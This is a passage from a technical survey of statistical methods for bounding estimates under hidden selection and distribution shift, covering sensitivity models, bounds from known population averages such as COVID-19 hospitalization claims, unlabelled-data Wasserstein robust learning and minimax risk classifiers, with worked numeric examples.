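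*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) addresses very small propensities, which caused problems in the fish study. It adds a second parameter alongside Λ so that the analysis can allow for both hidden selection and people who had almost no chance of receiving one of the treatments. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) proves lower bounds that no method can beat for confidence intervals when some data are missing, and shows that these bounds also apply to Tan's model when no characteristics are recorded.

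*SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) returns to distribution shift in the ordinary sense. A researcher studies one population to learn about another, whose characteristics she knows. She assumes that the density of outcomes given those characteristics differs between the two populations by at most a fixed factor in either direction. This two-sided limit again gives sharp bounds on the target mean, which she can use to design the study before collecting any data.

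*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) is the most direct attempt to narrow Tan's interval with further knowledge. An *instrumental variable* affects who receives a treatment but has no other influence on the outcome. In the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a lottery gave some low-income adults the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Winning changed their chance of being insured, and presumably affected their emergency department visits only through the insurance. Tan's model does not use such a variable. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen derive the sharp bounds under both assumptions. These bounds have explicit formulas when the outcome takes finitely many ordered values. For continuous outcomes, they give somewhat wider bounds that are practical to compute.

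Under Tan's model alone, any data are compatible with any Λ, including Λ = 1, so the analyst cannot learn from the data that she chose too small a value. Combining the model with the instrumental variable assumption restricts what the data can look like. If the data violate those restrictions, either the lottery affected the outcome other than through treatment or hidden selection was stronger than she assumed.

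## Known population averages: correcting a biased sample

The limits B and Λ are judgements, but censuses and well-designed surveys measure many population averages. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues use such averages to correct biased samples. Their main example is insurance claims from people with COVID-19. People on low incomes tend to seek care mainly when they are severely ill, so the claims overstate their risk of hospitalization. The source distribution Q describes the people in the claims, and the target P describes everyone who caught the disease. Reweighting the claims by age or income would not remove the bias, because a person's chance of appearing in the claims depends on the outcome.

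### The largest and smallest values that fit the averages

As before, the analyst knows the population averages m of some functions g, so a candidate density ratio w must satisfy E_Q[w·g] = m. The smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest over all candidates bound its true value. These bounds are sharp because each candidate corresponds to a population consistent with everything the analyst knows.

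A biased sample supplies one more constraint. If a share ρ of the population enters the sample, the population is a mixture of the people inside it and the people outside it:

P = ρ·Q + (1 − ρ)·U,

where U is the distribution of the unseen people. The ratio w is therefore at least ρ everywhere. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues impose this limit in all their experiments, since an agency often knows what fraction of a population its records cover. They impose no upper limit, so the unseen people could all be of a type that is rare in the sample.

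A mean, E_Q[w·ℓ], is linear in w, and so are the constraints. With finitely many kinds of case, finding its bounds is a linear programme. A conditional mean is harder. Let x mark people on low incomes and y mark people who went to hospital. The hospital rate among people on low incomes is E_Q[w·x·y]/E_Q[w·x], and w appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The Charnes–Cooper change of variables removes the difficulty. Set t = 1/E_Q[w·x] and v = t·w. The problem is then to minimise or maximise E_Q[v·x·y] subject to

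E_Q[v·x] = 1, E_Q[v·g] = t·m and v ≥ ρ·t,

all of which are linear in v and t. Dividing v by t recovers the ratio.

No such trick is available for regression coefficients, or for treatment effects that adjust for many characteristics. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues search for these bounds by gradient descent, which guarantees only a local optimum. If the search for the minimum stops too early, the lower bound will be too high and the interval may be too narrow. Their searches from several random starting points gave nearly identical values, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they found the true extremes.

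### Which averages help

The averages an analyst can look up may be only weakly related to what she wants to know. For example, suppose half of the infected people in a city appear in insurance claims, and the claims divide as follows.

| | Went to hospital | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Other | 0.06 | 0.54 |

In the claims, 30% of people on low incomes went to hospital. The analyst wants the rate among all infected people on low incomes. The claims cover half of the population, and the people in them who had low incomes and went to hospital make up 6% of the population. The official figures are the analyst's only information about the other half.

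| Known about all infected people | Hospital rate among those on low incomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 9% to 80% |
| Half have low incomes | 12% to 72% |
| 12% went to hospital | 9% to 39% |
| Both | 12% to 18% |

The hospital total narrows the interval most. People in the claims who went to hospital already make up 9% of the population, so only another 3% can have gone without appearing in the claims. With both figures, the interval excludes the 30% estimated from the claims. An average such as the share of women would not narrow the interval, because the unseen women and men could still all have low incomes and have gone to hospital. This holds even if sex predicts hospital treatment well in the claims, because without an upper limit on the ratio or a restriction on its form, the unseen people need not resemble the seen ones.

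Cortes-Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds will be vacuous if knowledge about one variable does not inform the others. They expect the method to help when the analyst knows something about how variables occur together. They also let the analyst restrict the form of the ratio. In the example, suppose that only going to hospital affects whether a person appears in the claims. The hospital total then determines the ratio completely, and the rate among people on low incomes is 21%. But this ratio also implies that 38% of people have low incomes, so if the census figure is 50%, the assumption is false and the programme has no solution. The analyst can therefore use extra averages to detect a wrong assumption as well as to narrow an interval.

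The official figures also provide bounds without any individual records. If 12% of people went to hospital and half have low incomes, the rate among those on low incomes is between 0 and 24%. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) derives such bounds from data on many groups. It uses the separate distributions of the variables to bound their joint distribution within each group, then combines the groups. In the city, adding the biased claims to the official figures narrows the interval from 24 percentage points to 6.

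### Earlier bounds from survey sampling

Survey statisticians had already bounded means from biased samples without using population averages. In 2013, Aronow and Lee assumed only that no one was more than γ times as likely as anyone else to enter the sample. A cutoff search like that of Zhao and colleagues then finds the smallest and largest possible means.

Miratrix and colleagues applied this bound to 847 Aymara students who took the mathematics test for admission to Chilean universities in 2008. These students averaged 502, and the study asked what the average would have been if every Aymara student had taken the test. With γ = 9, it lies between 410 and 591. At each end of that interval, the weights jump ninefold at a single score, which gives the implied population an abrupt break rarely seen in real test scores. If the analyst assumes that the population's scores are symmetric around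 some value, the interval shrinks to between 426 and 578. Assuming instead that the logarithm of their density is concave, which rules out multiple peaks and heavy tails, gives 414 to 589. Assuming a normal distribution would be much stronger and would reduce the interval to a point in large samples.

In the published version of their UK Biobank study of schooling and income, Tudball and colleagues assumed a logistic model of enrolment in which each characteristic could at most double or halve a person's odds of taking part. Under this model, the effect of the extra schooling lay between −1.34 and 0.94. But they found that the weights behind both endpoints implied an implausible population, in which about 96% of households earned more than the study's threshold of £31,000 a year, compared with 21% in official statistics.

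They then added four public figures one at a time: the study's response rate, the share of men, the share of households above that income, and the average age. The interval shrank to between 0.08 and 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.38. The income and age figures seemed to help most. The income figure is nearly an average of the outcome, like the hospital total in the example. Looking at the population that attains a bound is an easy way to choose which official statistic to look up next.

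*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) limits the difference between the averages of the seen and unseen values, instead of a ratio. In its example, a population has six members with values between 0 and 1, and the analyst sees three of them: 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Without a limit on the difference, the population mean could be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. If the difference is at most K, the mean is within K/2 of 0.1. The true mean is 0.417, so this range includes it only if K is at least 0.63. When the sampling is random, the analyst can calculate in advance how likely a given K is to be large enough, but she can't do this for a sample that people chose to enter.

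### Simulated data and census data

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested their bounds on two populations whose true values they knew. The first was a simulation with two outcomes, a group indicator and two background variables. The second came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, where they bounded the female unemployment rate. From each population, they drew a biased sample in which a person's chance of selection depended on the two background variables, which were citizenship and veteran status in the survey data.

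They varied the form of the ratio and then the averages. An arbitrary ratio may depend on every variable. A separable ratio is the sum of a function of the group and a function of the two selection variables, and a targeted ratio depends on the selection variables alone. In the other three settings the ratio was arbitrary and the analyst knew progressively more: part of the joint distribution of income and race, all of it, and finally the average outcome by race as well. (In the simulation, the second outcome and one background variable stood in for income and race.)

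They compared each interval with two chi-square balls. The first had the true divergence as its radius. The second was meant to be the smallest ball containing every distribution that fits the known averages, so an analyst could compute it without knowing the target. The table gives the interval endpoints, averaged over five runs.

| Setting | Simulation (truth 0.733): averages | Simulation: ball fitted to the averages | Census (truth 0.376): averages | Census: ball fitted to the averages |
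|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary ratio | 0.420 to 0.855 | 0.403 to 0.844 | 0.161 to 0.509 | 0.132 to 0.602 |
| Separable ratio | 0.671 to 0.786 | 0.475 to 0.814 | 0.371 to 0.383 | 0.129 to 0.433 |
| Targeted ratio | 0.697 to 0.816 | 0.501 to 0.800 | 0.366 to 0.385 | 0.129 to 0.433 |
| Part of income and race | 0.449 to 0.761 | 0.405 to 0.843 | 0.067 to 0.666 | 0.064 to 0.753 |
| All of income and race | 0.665 to 0.743 | 0.406 to 0.842 | 0.160 to 0.513 | 0.093 to 0.678 |
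| Income, race and outcome | 0.665 to 0.744 | 0.406 to 0.842 | 0.184 to 0.389 | 0.093 to 0.677 |

The ball with the true divergence gave 0.484 to 0.788 in the simulation and 0.208 to 0.451 in the census data. The known averages gave a narrower interval in seven of the twelve settings. Four of these had a separable or targeted ratio, and the other three had an arbitrary ratio with the fullest sets of averages. With an arbitrary ratio and fewer averages, the ball gave the narrower interval.

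The averages gave a narrower interval than the fitted ball every time, but in two of the simulated settings the upper end of that interval was slightly higher than the ball's. This should be impossible if the ball contains every distribution that fits the averages. The likely reason is that the ball's radius also came from a local search, which the paper acknowledges may have made the ball too small.

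The rows that add income and race are harder to explain. If the ratio can depend on every variable, learning more about income and race should not narrow the interval, for the reason given in the claims example. The unseen people could all be women without jobs, whatever their income and race. Yet the simulated interval's width falls from 0.31 to 0.08 when the analyst learns the rest of the joint distribution. Either the ratio was less flexible than the paper describes, or the gradient search stopped before reaching the extremes. The evidence that covariate averages alone beat a divergence ball is therefore weak.

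Restricting the form of the ratio leaves fewer values to determine. With five yes-or-no variables, an arbitrary ratio has 32 free values, while a ratio that depends on only two of them has four. A few averages nearly determine those four, and in the census data the targeted interval was only 0.019 wide. But the assumed form was correct because the researchers had designed the selection themselves. An analyst with real data has to guess which variables affected selection, and these experiments don't measure how much a wrong guess would matter. When only some of these variables are known, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) uses a heuristic algorithm to suggest the rest.

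The regression experiment bounded the coefficient on sex, whose true value was −0.305, in a linear model of the census outcome. An arbitrary ratio gave an interval of −0.492 to 0.062, which leaves the sign undetermined, and a separable ratio gave −0.305 to −0.303. With income, race and outcome averages, the interval was −0.304 to −0.079. Since the lower end, averaged over runs, is above the true value, the interval must have excluded the true value in at least one run, although the paper reports that the bounds always contained it. Sampling error or a local optimum could have caused this.

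### Hospital treatment for COVID-19

The real application uses over five million medical claims from COVID-19 patients in the United States. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues compared the risk of hospitalization between white patients and Black, Asian and Hispanic patients of the same age and with the same record of five other illnesses. They allowed the ratio to depend on race, income and whether the patient was hospitalized. The known averages were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) totals for hospitalizations in each racial group and its estimates of infections in each group, based on antibody surveys.

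All three groups had a higher risk than white patients across their entire intervals, so selection of the kind the model allows cannot explain away the difference. The paper shows the intervals only in a chart, without numerical endpoints. The November 2023 version and the version that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues published in 2024 are both inconsistent about which intervals are nearly points. The text names Black and Asian patients, but the caption names Black and Hispanic patients. The text is probably right, because it also recommends collecting better data on low-income Hispanic people, whose interval it describes as more sensitive to selection.

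The intervals are narrow partly because the CDC figures already determine most of the result. Together they fix the share of infected people in each racial group who were hospitalized, before any adjustment for age or illness. Given the assumed form of the ratio, only the split by income within each combination of race and hospital status can still vary. The adjustment relies on the claims, so if older or sicker people were more likely to appear in them than others of the same race, income and hospital status, the intervals would not account for it.

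The infection totals are also estimates, but the method treats them as exact. According to the paper that introduced it, wrong inputs can produce a wrong inference that looks robust. An analyst could replace each total with a range from the antibody survey, which would widen the interval. She could use the dual multipliers to see which totals matter most.

### Confidence intervals for the ends

A natural way to allow for sampling error is to replace the source averages with sample averages, solve the same programme, and move each end outwards by a multiple of its standard error. For a mean, the variance of the estimated end is approximately the variance of w·(ℓ − λ·g) across source cases, divided by the sample size, where w is the ratio that attains the bound and λ contains the dual multipliers. The term with λ accounts for sampling error in the constraints.

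Ignoring the error in the constraint can make the interval much too narrow. Tudball and colleagues give a deliberately simple example with 100 observations, in which the same sample average enters both the objective and the constraint. A nominal 95% interval that allows only for the error in the objective uses a standard error three times too small, and its actual coverage is about 70%.

The proof by Cortes-Gomez and colleagues needs three further conditions. The ratio must have a fixed number of parameters, because a separate weight for every person would add an unknown with each new observation. The optimum must be unique. The constraints must also satisfy a *constraint qualification*, which keeps the optimal value stable when the constraints change slightly. For means, they use Slater's condition, which requires some candidate to satisfy all the inequalities with room to spare. For regression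 coefficients, they need a different qualification and a smooth regression loss. The result applies to the true optimum, which a local search may not find.

These conditions can fail in ordinary problems. In the two-hospital example, suppose the known share of patients over 65 is exactly 0.30. The multiplier on the age share can then take any value from 0 to 1. One term in the estimated upper bound is the smaller of 0.30 and twice the sample share of older patients with errors. The doubled share averages 0.30, so sampling error can lower this term but never raise it above 0.30. With 1,000 patients, the estimated bound is too low by about 0.009 on average, and its estimation errors do not follow a normal distribution.

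The programme may also have no solution. Suppose 10% of source patients are over 65, the ratio limit is 2, and the known target share is 20%. In about half of all samples, however large, fewer than 10% of the patients are over 65, and even doubling their weight cannot raise their share to 20%. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) describes a related danger when an analyst estimates the equations that define the set. Small errors can make the equations appear to determine quantities that they leave free, and the interval then collapses to a point.

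More side information makes such failures more likely, because it leaves a thinner set of candidates. Voronin (2025) observes in *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* that estimators relying on Slater's condition become less accurate as the assumptions become more informative. If the condition fails, or if the optimum is not unique, the standard bootstrap is invalid for the sample programme. Voronin's estimator first replaces the constraints with a penalty for violating them, and uses the solution to find which constraints determine the bound. It then solves those constraints directly, which removes the bias from the penalty. The estimator's error shrinks at the usual square-root rate whenever the true set of candidates is non-empty and bounded. No estimator is uniformly consistent over all such problems, but the amount by which this one can overstate a lower bound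 vanishes uniformly, so it errs mostly on the safe side.

Budanova and Mbakop (2026), in *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing*, test whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution for each possible value of the bound, instead of estimating the optimum. The values that pass form the confidence interval. Their basic result requires only that the true optimal value be finite. Existing tests of this kind can give intervals that stay wide no matter how much data there is, so Budanova and Mbakop add estimated limits on the unknowns, which makes the intervals shrink at the square-root rate.

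When the constraints hold separately at each value of some recorded characteristics, the analyst solves a separate linear programme for each value. In *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, Ben-Michael (2025) averages the solutions, corrects the result for errors in the estimated inputs, and applies the method to the effects of enrolling in Medicaid. All three methods require linear programmes, so they can handle means and conditional means but not the regression coefficients for which Cortes-Gomez and colleagues used local search. The relaxed constraint set of Tudball and colleagues extends to such problems, but its guarantee also assumes that the computer has found the global optimum.

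## Unlabelled data: fixing the distribution of the inputs

Official statistics supply a few averages of the target distribution, but unlabelled cases, which record the inputs without the outcome, supply many more. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of scans that no doctor has yet read. With enough of them, an analyst can estimate the average of any function of the inputs, and therefore their whole distribution. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2021) uses this information to exclude distributions from a Wasserstein ball.

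The work first circulated in 2019, and its problem involves no shift. The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, but there are few labels. A small sample can lie far from the distribution that produced it, so the ball around the sample has to be wide enough to include that distribution.

### Why the ball alone fails

Frogner and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, minimising the worst-case loss over balls of different radii. They measured performance by the average probability the model gave to the correct class on test cases. The best radius was about 1% of the distance between the labelled sample and the test distribution. A ball that small doesn't contain the test distribution, so its guarantee doesn't apply. At larger radii the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and they were 0.5 for every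 patient long before the ball was large enough for the guarantee to apply.

Analysts usually choose the radius by cross-validation, which hides this problem. A small ball improves accuracy because it acts like regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients. Cross-validation picks the radius where this effect is most useful, which can be far too small for the guarantee. The protection also does not extend much beyond the chosen ball. On several datasets, Frogner and colleagues found distributions only slightly outside the ball on which the trained model did badly.

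To see what the unlabelled data contribute, suppose a classifier calls patients ill if their blood test score is above 0. The labelled sample has two patients, a healthy one with a score of −1 and an ill one with a score of +1. The unlabelled data show that half of all patients score −2 and the other half +2. Moving a patient's score by one point counts as a distance of 1, and so does changing a label. In truth, everyone at −2 is healthy and everyone at +2 is ill, so the true distribution is at distance 1 from the sample. To be safe, the analyst chooses a radius of 1.3.

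| What the analyst uses | Highest possible share of wrong predictions | Highest possible share of patients who are ill and missed |
|---|---|---|
| The ball | 100% | 100% |
| The distribution of scores | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| Both, and half of all patients are ill | 30% | 15% |

The ball alone allows every prediction to be wrong, because changing both labels uses only 1 of the 1.3 units. The scores alone also allow this, since they contain no information about who is ill. With both constraints, any candidate target must use 1 unit to move the scores to their actual values, which leaves 0.3 to change the labels of at most 30% of patients. Knowing how many patients are ill halves the share of missed illness but doesn't lower the overall error rate, because each patient relabelled from healthy to ill must be matched by one relabelled from ill to healthy.

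### From infinitely many constraints to an average

Fixing the distribution of a continuous input imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each region of the input space. Frogner and colleagues show that the problem still has a dual with finitely many unknowns. The argument is the same one used earlier for known averages, but applied to a plan for moving probability mass.

Any candidate target in the ball comes with a plan that matches each target case (x, y) to the labelled case i from which its mass came, at a cost c_i(x, y). The average cost is at most the radius ε, and each of the n labelled cases supplies a share 1/n of the mass. For any α ≥ 0 and any numbers β₁, …, β_n, adding and subtracting the same terms gives

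E_P[ℓ] = α·E[c_i(x, y)] + average of β + E[ℓ(x, y) − α·c_i(x, y) − β_i].

The first term is at most α·ε. In the last term, the plan determines which label and which labelled case go with each input x, and the analyst doesn't know the plan. But whatever it is, the expression in brackets cannot exceed M(x), its largest value over all labels y and all labelled cases i. M(x) depends only on x, whose distribution she knows. Therefore

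worst case of E_P[ℓ] = minimum over α and β of { α·ε + average of β + E[M(x)] }.

The derivation shows that the right side is an upper bound. Frogner and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal if the set of candidates is non-empty, the inputs lie in a bounded region, and the loss and cost satisfy mild continuity conditions. Without unlabelled data, the adversary could also choose the inputs, and the bound would contain the maximum of M(x) over all possible inputs instead of its average. In the blood test example, α = 1 and β = 0 are optimal. M(x) is then −1 at both scores, and the bound is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3.

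The analyst uses information about label shares in the same way, giving each label a multiplier λ_y, subtracting it inside the brackets and adding back λ_y times the label's share. If she knows only an interval for the share, she uses whichever end makes the bound larger. With 20 labelled cases and two labels, the dual in the paper has 25 unknowns.

To compute the bound, the analyst estimates the average of M(x) by its average over N unlabelled cases. If M(x) always lies in a range of width r, then by Hoeffding's inequality, adding r·√(log(1/δ)/(2N)) to the result gives a valid bound with probability at least 1 − δ. With r = 1, 10,000 unlabelled cases and 95% confidence, this adds about 0.012. The inequality assumes fixed multipliers and a fixed model, so the analyst should compute the final average on unlabelled cases not used for training.

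Stochastic gradient descent updates the model's parameters and the multipliers together. Each step draws some unlabelled cases and compares each one with every labelled case to find M(x). The computation per step therefore grows in proportion to the number of labelled cases, which could make the method impractical for large labelled datasets.

### Results on fourteen datasets

Frogner and colleagues tested logistic regression on 14 two-class datasets from the public UCI repository, using labelled samples of up to 1,000 cases. They computed the lowest average probability that the model could give to the correct class. A guarantee of 0.5 for this probability is vacuous, because a model that gives both classes equal probability achieves it on any data.

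The experiments used two kinds of information about the label shares. The "strong prior" gave the exact shares, which a user would have to get from an outside source. The "weak prior" was a 95% confidence interval for each share, calculated from the labelled sample.

| Method | Datasets with an informative guarantee at some sample size |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball alone | 1 of 14 |
| Ball, unlabelled data and weak prior | 11 of 14 |
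| Ball, unlabelled data and strong prior | 14 of 14 |

On the other 13 datasets, the ball alone also produced a model that gave both classes equal probability for every case, even with 1,000 labels. The weak prior failed on three datasets where ordinary logistic regression also struggled. The strong prior often gave an informative guarantee with fewer labels than the weak one.

These results compare only guarantees, and a model trained without any ball may predict just as well. *Relatively Smart* (2026) notes that, for learning in general, unlabelled data do not improve the best achievable worst-case error rates when nothing is assumed about the distribution, though they can help greatly for particular input distributions. In the UCI experiments, the ball is the assumption that makes unlabelled data useful, since it limits how far labels can stray from those of similar labelled cases.

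### Choosing the radius, and what the data can reveal about it

All of these guarantees used a radius that no user could have computed. For each labelled sample, Frogner and colleagues set the radius to the distance between that sample and the full dataset, labels included. The comparison was fair because the ordinary ball had the same radius, but it shows only how good the bound is for someone who already knows the right radius.

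The unlabelled data give a lower limit on the radius. If the radius is too small, no distribution in the ball matches the input distribution of the unlabelled data, so the set of candidates is empty. The analyst will notice because the dual value then decreases without bound. In the blood test example with β = 0 and α ≥ 1, the dual value is α·(ε − 1), which goes to minus infinity as α grows if ε is below 1. An ordinary ball always contains its own centre, so a radius that is too small can't be detected this way.

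For the upper end, Frogner and colleagues propose taking the largest radius at which the model remains confident. They observed that accuracy stayed flat as the radius grew from the smallest feasible value, until confidence dropped sharply. Up to that point, a larger radius gives more protection without reducing accuracy. In their experiments, requiring a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled cases was often enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. The rule does not guarantee this, however, because it selects the widest ball that still permits a confident model, whether or not the true distribution lies inside.

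The difficulty is greater under a real shift. The derivation doesn't require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution, so an analyst could use labelled source cases with unlabelled target cases. The ball must then be large enough to allow for the sampling error from the small sample, the change in the inputs and any change in the labels given the inputs. An empty set can reveal that the radius is too small for the change in the inputs, but the unlabelled data can't reveal a change in how labels depend on inputs.

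Suppose the relationship in the blood test example is reversed in the target, so patients at −2 are ill and patients at +2 are healthy. The unlabelled data are unchanged. The set with radius 1.3 is not empty and still gives a bound of 30%, but the classifier is wrong about every patient. The real target is at distance 2, and a ball of that radius gives a bound of 100% even with the unlabelled data. The weak prior can also fail, because an interval calculated from source labels may not contain the target's label shares.

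Frogner and colleagues also assumed that the unlabelled inputs are free of noise and that their distribution is known exactly. They suggested using a second ball around the unlabelled inputs instead, but could not tell whether the dual would still have finitely many unknowns.

### Unlabelled data from a shifted target

Other papers combine datasets more loosely. Blanchet and Kang's *Semi-Supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses unlabelled cases only to restrict where the worst-case distribution can put its mass. *Distributionally Robust Data Join* (2022) lets the labelled and unlabelled datasets come from different distributions, as long as both are close to the test distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) intersects Wasserstein balls around several datasets. If each ball has a 1% chance of not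 containing the target distribution, the bound from five balls holds with probability at least 95%, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their individual chances.

More recent work deals directly with the change in labels. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several labelled sources, such as different hospitals, and assumes that the target's label distribution given the inputs is a mixture of those in the sources. Unlabelled data from the target fix the distribution of its inputs.

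For a given model, the expected loss is linear in the mixing weights, so the worst mixture always consists of a single source. If the model would err on 12%, 18% and 25% of the target's patients under the label distributions of three hospitals, the bound is 25%. Group DRO, an older method, mixes whole source distributions, including the inputs, so it also covers mixes of patients that the unlabelled data rule out. In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues' method had a lower worst-case loss than Group DRO, as expected, since the comparison used the same worst case that their method minimises. They also provide confidence intervals for the fitted model's coefficients. These need a special construction because the estimates may not be approximately normal when the sources are very similar or one of them dominates.

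*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) combines mixtures of source label distributions with a Wasserstein ball around the unlabelled target inputs, which helps when there are few target inputs. It uses a version of the Wasserstein distance that lets each input move separately within a fixed distance, rather than limiting the average movement. Training minimises a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss. When there is only one source, the method draws ten random subsamples from it and treats them as ten sources.

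They tested transfer between the digit image datasets MNIST (handwritten), USPS (handwritten) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In three other tests, the target was a group absent from the training data, such as birds on an unusual background in the Waterbirds dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The digit results use ten unlabelled target images per class. "Best competitor" excludes a method trained on labelled target data.

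| Source and target | Trained on source only | Best competitor | Kim and colleagues | Same, radii chosen without target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.6 | 66.8 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| MNIST to USPS | 63.4 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.4 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 87.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 35.5 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

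For all columns but the first and last, ten labelled target cases per class guided the choice of settings. The last column is therefore the fairer guide for a user who has no target labels, and the gains there are still large in three of the six tests. The method fails on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label in the source but misleads in the target. A method trained on labelled target data reached 73.1% there. Subsamples of one source can offer only the relationships between inputs and labels that this source suggests, and the right one was apparently not among them. The experiments measure only accuracy, so they do not show how tight a guarantee the method could give.

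A limit on the change in labels can also be stated as a distance. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) uses the intersection of two divergence balls. One is centred on the source, and the other on a distribution that combines the target's inputs with the source's labels given those inputs. The true target has the same inputs as this second centre, so its distance from that centre is the average, over target inputs, of the divergence between the old and new label distributions. The second radius therefore directly limits how much the labels may change. The method requires the source and target to contain the same kinds of input. Its finite-sample guarantees cover models trained on source cases with weights between 1 and the full density ratio, but not the worst-case model.

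In the two-hospital example, the second centre is the covariate-shift distribution from the first section, with an error rate of 0.14. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar focus on other divergences, but their duality theorem also covers chi-square, which makes the numbers comparable. A radius of 0.04 around this centre limits the error rate to 0.14 + √(0.04 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the ball around the source. If the model's error rates doubled in both age groups, the true rate would be 0.28 and the target would lie at distance 0.175 from the second centre, well outside the ball. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar acknowledge that unlabelled target data cannot show whether the target lies within the chosen radius.

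Unlabelled data can also help correct prediction sets. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but a shift can lower the actual probability, called coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using Wasserstein and related distances, and extends the analysis to unlabelled test cases. Weighting the labelled cases to make this bound smaller substantially reduced the loss of coverage in the paper's experiments.

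## Intervals for feature averages: classifiers with a computed error bound

Unlabelled cases supply averages of the inputs alone. Labelled cases also supply averages that involve the outcome, such as how often a test result matches the patient's true condition, but a finite sample gives only estimates of these. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) therefore puts an interval around each average. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of inputs x and labels y under which the average of each feature Φᵢ(x, y) lies within λᵢ of an estimate τᵢ. A *minimax risk classifier* is the rule with the lowest worst-case error rate over this set. From here on, λ denotes the half-width of an interval, and μ replaces it as the symbol for the dual multipliers.

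### From intervals to a training problem

Suppose a classifier assigns label y to input x with probability h(y|x), so it errs on a case (x, y) with probability 1 − h(y|x). Since the set has no density-ratio limit, some combination of features must again lie above this loss in every possible case. This time the features involve the label, and the analyst can also design the classifier so that its loss stays below the combination.

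Take any coefficients μ, one per feature, and suppose a number φ satisfies

h(y|x) ≥ μ·Φ(x, y) − φ for every x and y.

The loss is then at most 1 + φ − μ·Φ(x, y), so under any candidate distribution P the error rate is at most 1 + φ − μ·E_P[Φ]. The average of feature i can lie anywhere from τᵢ − λᵢ to τᵢ + λᵢ. If μᵢ is positive the low end is the worst, and if it is negative the high end is. In both cases the interval adds λᵢ|μᵢ| to the bound:

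error rate ≤ 1 − μ·τ + φ + sum of λᵢ|μᵢ|.

How small can φ be? The probabilities h(y|x) sum to one over the labels. Adding up the condition on h over any non-empty set C of labels therefore shows that φ is at least (sum of μ·Φ(x, y) over C, minus 1)/|C|. Let φ(μ) be the largest of these values over all inputs and all sets C. A rule that meets the condition with φ = φ(μ) always exists, so the training problem is

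minimum over μ of { 1 − μ·τ + φ(μ) + sum of λᵢ|μᵢ| }.

The last term is an L1 penalty, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Practitioners usually choose a single penalty weight by cross-validation, but here each coefficient's weight is the uncertainty in its feature's average.

Mazuelas and colleagues prove that, under mild regularity conditions, the minimum equals the lowest worst-case error rate of any rule. Training therefore produces a classifier and an upper bound on its error, which holds if the true distribution is in the set. Several earlier methods also required every distribution in the set to have exactly the same input distribution as the training sample. A finite sample almost never matches the true distribution exactly, so the optimal value in those methods is not a bound on the error.

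### A rapid test and a drug that disturbs it

Suppose a clinic predicts an illness from a rapid test. The first feature is 1 if the test is right about the patient and 0 if it is wrong, and its sample average is 0.80. With this feature alone, the label the test indicates has score μ and the other label has score 0. The quantity to minimise is 0.5 − (0.3 − λ₁)μ for μ between 0 and 1, and (0.2 + λ₁)μ for μ above 1. If λ₁ is below 0.3, the best coefficient is 1, so the classifier follows the test and its error bound is 0.20 + λ₁. If λ₁ is above 0.3, the test may be no better than a coin toss, so the best coefficient is 0 and the bound is 0.5.

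Now suppose that 10% of the patients take a drug that interferes with the test, so that the test is right for only one in ten of them. For patients on the drug, the second feature is +1 if the test is right and −1 if it is wrong. For everyone else, it is 0. Its average is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. If λ₂ is below 0.08, the best coefficients are 1 and −1. The classifier then reverses the test result for patients on the drug, and the bound is 0.12 + λ₁ + λ₂. If λ₂ is above 0.08, the second coefficient is zero.

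For m features, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. With n labelled cases, the interval for a feature with range r has a half-width of r·√(log(2m/δ)/(2n)). The results below use 95% confidence and the same sample averages throughout.

| Labelled patients | λ₁ | λ₂ | Coefficients | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 1 and 0 | 0.247 |
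| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 1 and −1 | 0.164 |

With 1,000 patients the drug's effect is too uncertain to use, and the penalty removes it.

### What the bound guarantees

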